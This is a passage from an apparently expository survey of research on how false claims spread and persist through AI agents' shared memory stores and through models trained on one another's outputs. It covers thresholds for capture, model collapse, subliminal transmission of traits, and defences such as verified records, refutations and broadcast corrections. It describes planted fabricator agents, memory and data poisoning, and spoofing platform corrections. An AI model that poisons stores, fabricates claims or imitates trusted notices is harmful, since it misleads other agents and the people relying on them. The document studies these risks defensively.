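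Gemma's results from other starting points also suggest that the topic matters. When only one record in ten was false at the start, half of 20 runs were still captured. In the table, Gemma repeats a lone false record 3% of the time. At that rate, R is about 0.24, and only about two records in 160 should be false. Perhaps Gemma favours the false figure on some topics, whatever the store holds. Those topics would contribute little to the left side of the table, because their stores would soon fill with false records. In a related test on nine topics, all five models ended with mostly false stores on four of the topics and mostly true stores on the other five.

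If so, the loop mainly amplifies a preference that the model already has, and luck in the early retrievals matters less. A researcher could test this by running the same topic many times with different random retrievals. If a topic nearly always ended the same way, the model's preference would explain the split.

### What a captured store still contains

A store that never deletes records can't become entirely false if it began with a true one. In the main test, at most 159 of the final 160 records (99.4%) could be false. Four of the first seven captured runs ended within two records of that maximum.

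The truth can therefore still be found, though rarely. With one true record among 160, a retrieval of eight records includes it 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues also built stores that were 90% false and questioned four models about them. The models gave the true figure 13% to 23% of the time when asked once. When asked eight times, with a new retrieval each time, they gave it at least once for 63% to 75% of questions. The information may therefore still be in the store when models score low on questions asked once, but asking repeatedly doesn't show which answer is right.

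### The threshold with real facts

To test the threshold outside an invented world, Chen and colleagues used the capitals of 36 real places and planted another real capital as the false answer. Each of the 360 runs started with one record in ten false. For each run, they checked whether the agent repeated lone false records more than one time in eight. That check correctly indicated whether the false share would end above or below 10% in 353 runs.

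That success is less impressive than it sounds. Only 19 of the runs were captured, so predicting a decline every time could have been right in as many as 341. The copy rate also came from the same run whose direction it was meant to predict, and an agent that keeps repeating lone false records is bound to accumulate them. The result confirms that the arithmetic describes the loop, but testing it as a forecast would require measuring the copy rate before starting the loop.

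The models repeated false claims less often when they knew the answer better. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the false capital 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. With invented companies, the rate was 100%. Tests with invented companies therefore exaggerate the danger for well-known facts, but they may be a fair guide for new products and private files.

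### How the search chooses records

Real search tools rank records by how well they match a question, but the threshold assumes that every record is equally likely to be retrieved. Chen and colleagues compared several retrieval rules in a smaller test, and these are the shares of runs captured under each:

| Records retrieved | Captured, starting 10% false | Captured, starting 90% false |
|---|---|---|
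| Eight at random | 53% | 93% |
| One at random | 0% | 100% |
| Eight most similar to the question | 3% | 100% |
| Most similar, one per distinct answer | 90% | 83% |

The question doesn't contain the figure, so a similarity search can't separate true records from false ones. In a preliminary check, the search returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps. The agent therefore keeps giving much the same answer, and the search seldom returns its new notes. This largely breaks the loop between what the agent writes and what it later reads, so the initial records determine the outcome.

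An agent that retrieves one record and repeats it has C(1) = 1, exactly 1/k for k = 1, so the false share tends neither to rise nor to fall. Starting at 10%, it would end above half in only about 1 in 500 runs, which fits the 0% in the table.

When the search returned only one record per distinct answer, a single false record had as much weight as nine true ones, and most stores that began 10% false ended up mostly false. The search also had to fill the remaining places with unrelated records, which may have contributed.

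Chen and colleagues predicted that similarity search would make capture more common, but in mostly true stores it made capture less common. They first proposed that similarity search narrows the range of answers retrieved, and later that it reduces the variation between retrievals. Neither explanation passed its test. Applying the 1/k threshold to a ranked search therefore requires measuring which records the search returns.

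### Fifteen verified records, early or late

A developer can add verified true records to a store, but checking them takes time and money. Chen and colleagues started with a store that was 90% false, added 15 verified records during the 150 steps, and varied only the timing. Adding these records helped more clearly than the other measures they tried, including a majority check and source marks.

| When the 15 records arrived | Dilution: false share multiplied by | Runs captured (of 15) |
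|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 3 (20%) |
| Evenly spread | 0.72 | 5 (33%) |
| At the end | 0.91 | 6 (40%) |
| Never | 1.00 | 7 (47%) |

The middle column follows from a simple formula. Adding one true record to a store of n leaves the number of false records unchanged, so it multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1). If 15 true records arrive in a row when the store holds ten, the factors are

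10/11 × 11/12 × … × 24/25 = 10/25 = 0.40

If they arrive when the store holds 145, the product is 145/160, or 0.91. The calculation leaves out anything the agent itself writes in between.

All three schedules add the same number of true records, so their direct contribution to the final store is the same. Early records have a larger overall effect because the agent reads them over a longer period and may repeat them in its own notes. Adding 15 true records to a store of 10,000 would lower the false share by only about 0.15% of its value. The planted articles about the Apollo-9 wristband also had the advantage of arriving first. It makes sense to check the first few records on a new topic most carefully.

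Adjacent rows in the table differ by only one or two runs. When Chen and colleagues accidentally ran the three schedules twice, the results for two of them changed by one run. A much larger test, with 220 runs per schedule and at least 45 verified records, produced the same order. With 45 records, the final false share averaged 59% of the highest possible level when the records came early, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came late.

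The larger test also suggests that early true records help less than it first seemed. Adding 45 of them brought the false share down to 21% of the highest possible level on the original three topics, but only to 59% on the new topics. So a store that begins with nine false records can end up mostly false even after 45 true ones arrive early, which again suggests that models tend towards the false figure on some topics.

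### Several agents writing to one store

The agent in these experiments read only its own notes and the records it was given. If several agents share a store, the threshold applies to their average copy probability, weighted by how many records each agent writes. Suppose nine agents repeat a lone false record 5% of the time and a tenth repeats it 90% of the time. If they all write equally often, the average is 13.5%, and with k = 8 the reproduction number is 1.08. If the tenth agent writes twice as much as each of the others, the reproduction number rises to 1.6. One agent can therefore push a store above the threshold even when the other nine alone would keep it well below.

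A fabricator can also keep a claim in the store when R is below 1. If it writes 1% of all records and R is 0.5 for the other agents, the false share settles at about 2%, because the others copy some of what the fabricator writes.

Dilution works only if agents also record true answers. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, honest agents published only if they accepted the false claim, so the share of articles about it that were false could not fall.

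In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents different sources and let them write to a shared store for six rounds. Another agent then answered a question using only the store. When the store held one false claim and no true alternative, this agent asserted the claim 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. When a true claim was also present, it gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. With three or more false records beside a true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of cases. As in the single-agent experiments, the probability of copying depended on what else was in the store.

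Li and colleagues also tested whether reading the store made agents write more falsehoods. With Claude Opus 5, the six agents wrote an average of 8.3 statements per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, but only 0.5 per run were false in both cases. The false records came from the agents' own sources, and the loop of reading and writing added at most one across 60 runs. Six rounds may be too few for this loop to matter, and agents with their own sources depend less on the store than agents with nothing else to read.

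Stores can also pass habits from one agent to another. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write four answers to each task, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which to store. A second agent, which had no such evaluator, retrieved the stored answers as examples. Liu measured how far the second agent's answers differed from those of an agent that read an unbiased store.

Only the oldest of the three models tested, DeepSeek V4-Chat, picked up the habit, with a score of 13.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero, though Liu tested the Claude model only once. V4-Chat's score fell by 84% when a language model first merged and summarised similar records. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

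The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the stored answers averaged 298 words with the biased evaluator and 290 without it. Liu also reports no safe level of contamination, but the lowest level tested was 20%. The second agent never wrote anything back to the store, so the experiment shows that a habit can pass through a store once but doesn't show whether it can sustain itself there. Results about answer length may also not apply to false claims, because a model that imitates the length of an example may still check its facts.

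### Stores that delete or overwrite

Deleting records at random doesn't change the threshold, because it removes true and false records in proportion to their shares. But it does remove the ceiling, because the agent can no longer retrieve the truth once the last true record is deleted.

Deletion also makes late corrections more useful. In a store that always holds 20 records, a verified record that replaces a random old one multiplies the false share by 19/20 on average, no matter when it arrives. Fifteen in a row multiply it by 0.46 on average. In a store that never deletes, the effect of 15 verified records shrinks as the store grows. But in the 20-record store, later answers can replace the verified records too, so the improvement may not last.

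Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse a memory with a fixed number of slots. Suppose a correct slot becomes wrong with probability u at each step, and a wrong slot becomes correct with probability v. If e is the share of wrong slots, it stops changing when u(1 − e) = ve, which gives

e = u/(u + v)

If u = 2% and v = 8%, a fifth of the slots are wrong in the long run, however many were wrong at the start. Yang and colleagues prove that the long-run share of wrong slots can't exceed this if u is the highest chance of a slot going wrong and v is the lowest chance of a correction. In their work, an error is a memory whose usefulness the system has misjudged, but the same arithmetic would apply to false claims.

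The formula gives a single outcome because u and v are constant. If the agent fills each slot by copying from the others, u rises as more slots become false, and the store can again end up mostly true or mostly false. Overwriting therefore prevents this split only if corrections come from outside the store.

Many agents rewrite their whole memory at each step, and in doing so they may keep a false record or lose a true one. In a simulated house described in *KEEPER* (2026), an agent had noted that it was in the bathroom and that a pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then saw that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. When it next rewrote its notes, it corrected the room but kept the error about the pot.

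*AMBER* (2026) measured how long agents that overwrote their memory kept feedback about an action rejected by the environment. The feedback was still in memory after one step in every run, after two steps in 26% of runs, and after five steps in fewer than 1%. An agent that has lost this feedback is likely to try the rejected action again. Agents that overwrote their memory repeated a rejected action 2.0 times on average, compared with 1.3 times for agents that only added records.

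Rewriting can also raise the copy probability. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory systems turn tentative remarks into flat statements, and that agents respond more to how confident a record sounds than to its source. If one agent notes that a battery "may last forty days" and the memory system stores "the battery lasts forty days", the next agent has less reason to doubt the figure.

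## When agents are trained on one another's outputs

A model can learn a false claim in training from web pages, reports or work records that earlier models wrote. Deleting every false record from a shared store does not remove the claim from that model.

### Claims without a source

If an agent finds the Apollo-9 claim by searching, it can cite the page, and someone can take the page down. Neither is possible once a model has learned the claim in training. Every copy of the model then has the claim, so cutting the links between agents or ending their sessions doesn't remove it.

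Training on a false claim makes a model more likely to assert it. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested this by further training models on text that repeatedly contradicted well-established facts. Probability moved from the right answers to the wrong ones, while the models' overall uncertainty hardly changed. The shift carried over to new wordings and, less reliably, to other languages.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it registers a statement as false. Models that had each learned one false fact from training documents scored 0.006 for their own fact and 0.324 for the other models' facts. The researchers also put false facts in the prompt and argued against them twice. The original model still held to them in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for models trained to accept such facts.

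A model can assert a claim without relying on it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. The models then gave the planted answer to between 95.8% and 100% of direct questions. In games where the same fact should have guided a decision, choices based on the planted answer rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some models also gave the right answer when asked directly but leaned towards the false one in their decisions.

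Part of a claim may also survive. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false posts about a bushfire that exaggerated the number of arrests for arson. Some models stopped repeating the exaggerated number but still asserted that there had been arrests for arson.

### A threshold for training

A simple map shows when a claim can last from one model to the next. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real system. Let f be the share of statements on a topic in the training data that make the false claim. A model trained on these data writes new text on the topic, in which the false share is h(f). Developers then build the next set of training data from this text and a fraction c of freshly verified statements. The next false share is

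(1 − c)h(f)

Suppose h(0) = 0, so models never invent the claim. While the false share f is small, h(f) is close to h′(0)f, where h′(0) is the slope of h at zero. Each generation then multiplies f by about (1 − c)h′(0), which acts as a reproduction number. A rare claim dies out if this number is below 1. If h′(0) = 1.5, c must exceed one third for the claim to die out.

For an example of h with this slope, suppose that training raises the odds of the false claim, f/(1 − f), by half. Then

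h(f) = 1.5f/(1 + 0.5f)

Without verified data, a claim that starts at 1% passes 50% in the twelfth generation. If a share c of the training data is verified, setting f = (1 − c)h(f) gives a long-run false share of 1 − 3c. The claim therefore settles at 70% when c is 10%, 40% when c is 20%, and 10% when c is 30%. Verified data limits how common the claim becomes even when there is too little of it to eliminate the claim.

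The slope depends on how a model turns its training data into text. If the model repeats each claim as often as it appeared in the training data, then h(f) = f, and any steady supply of verified data eventually removes a false claim. If the model always gives the most common answer, a rare false claim disappears in one generation, but a false claim with a small majority becomes the only answer. The slope exceeds 1 only if the model favours the false claim, perhaps because the false version is simpler or sounds more confident.

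The 1/k threshold for a store that agents retrieve from does not apply to training, because an agent reads only a few records at a time, while training averages over the whole collection. Chen and colleagues also point out this difference.

The fraction c has to be calculated for the claim's topic, because a huge training set may contain verified text on most subjects and none on the Apollo-9 wristband. For the wristband, c would be 0 and f close to 1, so the threshold would offer no protection.

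### How much of the web do models write?

Much of the training text for language models comes from the public web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors made by AI-text detectors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

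AI text was most common on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, where it appeared on 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text, but probably also less information about obscure products and local matters.

These figures do not establish that f = 24% or c = 76%. Most AI-written statements may well be true, and a person writing a page may have copied a claim from a chatbot or made it up. The overall share is also a poor guide to any single topic, since machine-written articles could make up a quarter of the web but all of the coverage of an invented wristband.

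### Model collapse

Most research on training models on model-written text concerns the loss of variety and quality. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe model collapse as a process in which models first lose rare content and eventually produce text that bears little resemblance to the original data. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process.

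Later generations of models had higher perplexity on real Wikipedia text, meaning they predicted it less well. The damage was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

Rare content disappears partly by chance. An item that makes up one in a thousand statements may not appear in a sample of a thousand, and once it is missing, later generations can't recover it from the data. In the simplest model that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, this continues until only one item is left. The probability that a given item is the one left equals its original share.

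In this model, false claims have no advantage over true ones. A claim of either kind that starts with a 10% share takes over in 10% of runs and vanishes in the other 90%, so its average share stays at 10%.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found that chance explains collapse almost completely in a very simple language model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model lost 80% of the rare words in twelve generations when trained on *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output. A formula for random sampling predicted the remaining share to within three percentage points. But OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, while the formula predicted 33%, probably because each generation started again from the original pretrained weights.

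A loss of quality can produce false statements that don't spread. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the first model trained on generated text introduced an error when it continued a passage about medieval churches by mentioning a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The printed output of the fifth model, given the same passage, is about something translated into more than 100 languages and doesn't repeat the error.

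### Replacing data or adding to them

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced old data with new. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each generation's output. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories and measured how well each predicted stories it had not seen. The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved when the data accumulated.

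Models still got worse when the researchers replaced the data with ever larger synthetic sets, so size alone did not explain the difference. Accumulating data also kept the error roughly constant in models that generate molecular shapes. In models that generate faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that accumulation keeps the total error bounded in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. With replacement, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation i adds error roughly in proportion to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

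Accumulating data can slow the growth of a false claim without stopping it. In the illustrative map with c = 0, a claim that starts at 1% reaches 28% after nine generations if each dataset replaces the last. If each new dataset is added to the old ones in equal amounts, the claim reaches only 2.4% because the earlier data dilute it, but it keeps growing. Accumulation also slows the decline of a claim that is below the threshold, since the old false statements stay in the data.

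### Fresh and verified data

Several later results concern how much outside information a chain of models needs. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that, in a simple statistical model, gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. In the map for false claims, a developer could safely reduce c as long as c stayed above the threshold, but would have to know the slope for each claim, which is hardly realistic.

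Real data can also fail to protect a model that learns from unstable models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models as points in a graph, with links showing which models learn from which. In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The three drift ever further from the truth, and the fourth collapses too, even if most of its data are real. The proofs cover linear regression and related methods over an unlimited number of rounds, so they don't show how soon a language model would degrade.

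A model that never updates counts as a stable source in this theory. That is reasonable for collapse, because the model's errors don't grow. But if it outputs a false claim, it would keep supplying that claim to every model that learns from it, so a network can avoid collapse and still contain a falsehood permanently.

Checking generated data before training helps only as far as the checker is right. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a verifier accept or reject each generated example. After 40 rounds of retraining, an image model that started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits produced much clearer digits with the verifier and badly degraded ones without it. However, they prove for linear regression that retraining eventually converges to the verifier's estimate, and that a stricter verifier changes only how fast it gets there.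 If the same holds for factual claims, a verifier that accepts the claim about the Apollo-9's sensor because eleven articles agree will not remove it.

A model's own confidence is a doubtful substitute. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that filtering by confidence can prevent collapse under certain conditions. In Le's experiments, though, keeping the half of the samples that OPT-125m rated most likely preserved 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half preserved 57%. Confidence and likelihood are not quite the same, and neither study tracked a false claim, but a false claim that a model makes confidently would presumably pass either filter.

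Realistic data selection has shown only modest benefits so far. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds of continued pretraining with large amounts of synthetic data, and that selecting the data only partly reduced the decline.

The supply of fresh data may also shrink as models improve. In a theoretical model by Le, people can find out a fact for themselves or ask a language model for free. If a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out themselves reduces that by 0.3, people switch to asking until the language model is right 70% of the time, when both choices are worth 0.7. If 5% of facts change between generations, about 12% of the training data is then fresh, which would be too little to stop a false claim with a slope of 1.5. Le tested this only in simulations.

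### Facts that go out of date

Le's experiments also include the closest thing to a study of specific false claims across generations. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences such as "X lives in Y." Between generations, each person moved with a fixed probability. Each new training set combined fresh text giving the current cities with text written by the previous model. If a model still gave a person's old city, that was therefore a checkable false claim that had once been true.

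Some chains restarted from the original pretrained weights at every generation, while others continued from the previous generation's weights. For chains with 30% fresh data, the table gives the percentage of people for whom the model named the current city or an outdated one, averaged over generations 6 to 10.

| People who move per generation | Restart: current | Restart: outdated | Continue: current | Continue: outdated |
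|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 55 | 5 |
| 10% | 18 | 3 | 50 | 8 |
| 20% | 15 | 5 | 40 | 14 |
| 40% | 12 | 8 | 28 | 21 |

Continuing training from the old weights preserved both true and false claims. At every rate of change, the resulting models gave more current addresses than the restarted ones, but also more outdated ones. A developer who regularly updates the same model may therefore need to check old facts more carefully than a developer who restarts each time.

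Fresh data reduced outdated answers. When 40% of people moved, restarted models with 10% fresh data gave outdated answers for 10% of people. The figure was 7% with 50% fresh data and at most 3% with only fresh data.

Le's equations assume that copying can lose a claim but never amplify it, meaning a slope of at most 1. An outdated address then fades unless the world keeps producing new outdated addresses. For the restarted chains, the equations predicted the share of outdated answers with an average error of 1.5 percentage points for moderately common facts and 2.5 for rare ones. The fit is decent, but only a few percent of answers were outdated, so it is weak evidence that no amplification occurred.

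These claims also differ from planted ones because nobody promoted the old addresses, and the training data contained a competing true statement for many of them. Le reports overall shares of outdated answers, so the results don't show how long a typical false address survived or whether some became more common.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Models can also pass on tendencies through text that doesn't mention those tendencies. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the result. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, occurred only when the two models had the same or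 closely matched starting points. It did not occur when the numbers were only included in a model's prompt.

In another test, the teacher had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. A student trained on its numbers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time and made 2% more false statements on the TruthfulQA benchmark. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that faithful paraphrases can also carry a preference. Training on them raised a student's preference for an animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of that animal.

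Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside such experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point.

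The experiments used different training signals, which may explain the disagreement. Nief and colleagues trained students on the numbers a teacher wrote, while the students in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry much more information than the written text, and a developer who collects web pages doesn't have them.

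None of these experiments passed a particular false claim from one model to another. TruthfulQA covers many misconceptions, so a small rise in false answers could reflect a general change in behaviour. A preference for owls only makes a familiar answer more likely. Teaching a student a claim about the Apollo-9, a product it had never encountered, seems much harder to do through a list of numbers. False claims more plausibly spread through text that states them openly.

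### Has anyone followed one claim?

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers planted one false claim and followed it through several generations of agents trained on one another's outputs. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes close in one respect, because it shows how the answer to a single question changed over eleven generations of Gemma 3 1B. The question was about the opponents of an alliance in ancient India, and the right answer was "Brahminic orthodoxy".

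When half of the training data was synthetic, the model answered correctly in generations 1, 2 and 4. In generations 6 and 11 it chose a wrong answer, "Legalistic asceticism", giving it a probability of 98% by generation 11. With only synthetic data, it chose the same wrong answer in generation 2 and produced gibberish by generation 11. Nobody had planted the wrong answer, and the training text came from general Wikipedia articles. The model probably lost the right answer through repeated training rather than by copying the wrong one from its predecessor.

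*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) follows specific claims through articles that models read as input, without retraining the models. After reading the articles, models included more complete false claims in their writing but explicitly endorsed them less. A model trained on such writing might learn a false claim even if the writer had only attributed it to someone else.

A researcher could measure the slope h′(0) without running a long chain by training several copies of a model on data with different small shares of the false claim, then counting how often each copy asserts it in ordinary work. The existing tests with large numbers of false documents don't measure this slope, because the threshold depends on what happens when the claim is rare.

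## Forgetting, refutation and correction

In Xie and colleagues' runs, agents almost never dropped a false claim on their own, so something else has to remove the claim, contradict it or keep it from persuading more agents. The table sorts five ways of doing this by what each changes in the models described so far.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Records expire | Agents find false records for a shorter time | Agents that already hold the claim |
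| Agents forget | Adopters drop the claim sooner | False records, which can mislead the same agents again |
| A refutation in the shared store | Fewer searches lead to adoption, and some adopters reject the claim | Agents that don't search or don't find it |
| A correction sent to every agent | Adopters reject the claim, and other agents learn that it is false before they meet it | False records |
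| A warning in advance | Fewer exposures lead to adoption | Agents that already hold the claim |

In the earlier example, the claim had a reproduction number of 3.0, with 0.5 from messages and 2.5 from the shared store. If records expire twice as fast, the store's part halves and the total falls to 1.75. If adopters forget the claim twice as fast, or a warning halves the chance of adoption per exposure, both parts halve and the total falls to 1.5. None of these measures stops the claim alone, but faster expiry and the warning together bring the number below 1, to 0.875.

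Expiry and forgetting remove true claims as well as false ones. A store that deletes every record after a day also deletes its refutations, and an agent that forgets a false claim when its session ends will usually forget the correction too.

### When agents forget a correction

A single correction sent to every agent turns adopters and susceptible agents into corrected ones, but the effect wears off as they lose the correction. Unlike the other measures, it doesn't permanently change any of the rates.

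Suppose that, in the same example, a correction persuades every agent and each keeps it for ten days on average. After t days, a share of 1 − exp(−t/10) has lost the correction and is susceptible again. If false records remain in the store, the claim can start to grow once this share exceeds 1/3, because each adoption would cause three more if everyone were susceptible. The share reaches 1/3 after 10 × ln 1.5, or about four days, so repeating the correction every four days would keep it below the threshold. Deleting the false records as well would prevent the claim from returning unless someone planted it again.

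An agent can remember a correction and still not act on it. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when the agents had recalled them. Someone who tests whether an agent can repeat a correction may therefore overestimate how well the correction works.

### How much checking removes a hoax?

*Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes* (Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues, 2015) models a hoax and its debunking as two rumors that compete for the same people. James Kauffman of the University of Virginia, who helped the researchers, had debunked a false story about a letter but saw it start spreading again from time to time.

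Each person in the model is susceptible, a believer or a fact checker. Believers spread the hoax and fact checkers spread the debunking. At each step, a susceptible person with neighbours in either group becomes a believer or a fact checker with total probability β. Which one they become depends on how many neighbours are in each group and on the hoax's credibility α, which lies between 0 and 1. A believing neighbour counts (1 + α)/(1 − α) times as much as a fact-checking one, so when α = 0.5, one believer counts as much as three fact checkers.

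Believers check the hoax with probability v per step and become fact checkers. Believers and fact checkers both forget with probability ω per step and become susceptible again. The hoax disappears if

v ≥ 2αω/(1 − α)

Tambuscio and colleagues derive this condition by assuming that everyone has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose that nearly everyone who knows about the hoax is a fact checker, and that the number of informed people is steady because as many people forget at each step as take up either story. A fraction ω of informed people forget at each step. If believers make up a share x of informed people, a fraction of about x(1 + α)/(1 − α) of those who replace the forgetters choose the hoax. New believers therefore appear at a rate proportional to ωx(1 + α)/(1 − α), while existing believers stop believing at a rate proportional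 to (ω + v)x. The hoax shrinks if the second rate is larger, which gives the condition above.

The required level of checking depends only on the hoax's credibility and on forgetting. The spreading rate β doesn't affect it because both stories spread at that rate. If β is higher, susceptible people choose a story sooner, but fewer people are susceptible, and the number who choose per step still equals the number who forget.

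| Credibility α | Checking needed per step if 5% forget | Checking needed per step if 10% forget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% |

The hoax persists below the required level. With 10% forgetting, 5% checking and β = 0.5, the formulas give a long-run share of believers of 23% at α = 0.3 and 52% at α = 0.8. Simulations on random, scale-free and Facebook networks agreed with the formulas.

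For the most credible hoaxes, the table doesn't support Tambuscio and colleagues' conclusion that a relatively small amount of checking can eliminate even a very credible hoax. Their simulations tested checking levels of up to 30%, which is enough only up to α = 0.6 if 10% forget. Above α = 0.82, no permitted level of checking satisfies the condition, because the model requires forgetting and checking to add up to less than 100%.

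Forgetting helps the hoax in this model because debunking already circulates. Nearly everyone has taken a side, so the hoax can gain new believers only among people who have forgotten, and its higher credibility gives it an advantage with them. In the simpler models, where no correction circulates, forgetting mostly reduces the number of believers. A developer who regularly wipes agents' memories may therefore slow a new claim but help an old one that most agents have learned to reject.

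A follow-up paper, *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking* (Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues, 2016), divided the network into a gullible group and a sceptical group. When 10% forgot per step, links between the groups reduced belief in the hoax because they carried the debunking to gullible people. When 80% forgot, the same links brought the hoax to sceptics who had forgotten it was false. By this reasoning, connecting a sceptical reviewer to a group of gullible agents helps only if the reviewer remembers what it has rejected.

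Neither paper fits the model to real hoaxes. The model also includes a group that actively spreads the debunking, which many agent systems lack. An agent that rejects a claim may leave it out of its report, so its neighbours receive no correction.

### Four defences against invented claims

Yu and colleagues tested defences in their experiment with 540 invented claims and a searchable web. They used Qwen3-8B in the complete graph and kept the fabricator active only from the seed round to round 4. The table shows the result of each defence in round 10.

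| Defence | When it applied | Honest agents that accepted the claim | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder in the prompt | Throughout | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels on official sources | Throughout | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refutation article | From round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | From round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

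The reminder told agents to judge independently and to assess information from other sources before relying on it. The advice was sound but gave them no new evidence. An agent that followed it would find several articles supporting the claim and none against it.

Repeated exposure may also have weakened the reminder's effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of adopting a claim in each round and never drops it. After ten rounds, the probability that it has adopted the claim is 99.9%. If a reminder halves the chance per round to 25%, that probability is still 94%. A warning that clearly changes a single answer can therefore have very little effect on the outcome of a long discussion.

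The labels marked every original background page as official, but none of those pages mentioned the invented things. An agent that trusted the labels completely would still have found nothing to contradict the fabricator's claims about the Smart Band Rowan. Labels might work better where an official source lists all of a company's products, because an agent could then notice that an invented one is missing.

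The refutation article and the broadcast correction both addressed the specific claim. They started after the claim had spread and had only five rounds to take effect, yet they did much better than the two defences in place from the start.

A different language model, Mistral Small 3.2, wrote the refutations. Each disputed a post that made the claim and explained why the post's reasons did not establish it. The broadcast was shorter. It said that a review had found the claim false and that agents should not treat it as fact, but it gave no reasons.

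The broadcast probably did better partly because it reached everyone. A refutation had to compete with up to thirty supporting articles for three places in the search results. All five honest agents searched with the same words, so either all of them found the refutation or none did. That would explain why 53.0% of claims still had unanimous support, only slightly below the overall acceptance rate of 57.1%. After the broadcast, most of the remaining acceptance came from groups whose agents disagreed with one another.

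The broadcast also appeared to come from the platform, and this authority may have made it more persuasive than an ordinary article. Sending the refutation article directly to every agent would separate the effect of reach from that of authority.

The final rates also don't show whether the agents that still accepted a claim had ignored the correction, or had believed the correction for a round or two and then returned to the claim. Either is possible, because false articles were still in the search results. Yu and colleagues did not combine the broadcast with deleting those articles, though that combination seems the most promising.

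### Someone has to know first

A specific correction works only if someone has found the claim, shown that it is false and identified the agents that need to know. Yu and colleagues could write a correction for every claim because they had invented all 540. A reminder needs none of this, so a developer can use it against claims that nobody has noticed yet.

*Hoaxy* (2016), which describes a system for tracking misinformation on Twitter, reports that fact checks typically appear about 13 hours after the misinformation. An AI model praised the Apollo-9 two hours after the promotional articles appeared. If the number of adopters of a claim doubled every two hours, it would be about 90 times as large after 13 hours. Xie and colleagues' interventions and the experiments with verified records both suggest that late corrections also leave more errors to fix.

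Qwen3-8B agents gave up most of the false claims after a broadcast notice that contained no evidence, and they might give up true claims just as easily. In that case, anyone who could imitate the platform's notices would have a powerful way to spread falsehoods. The experiment didn't include true claims, so it didn't test how well agents tell a justified correction from a false one.

### False testimony after the deceiver leaves

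The fabricator's articles stayed on the web in the tests by Yu and colleagues. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false claim also outlasts its source when agents share only testimony and a discussion.

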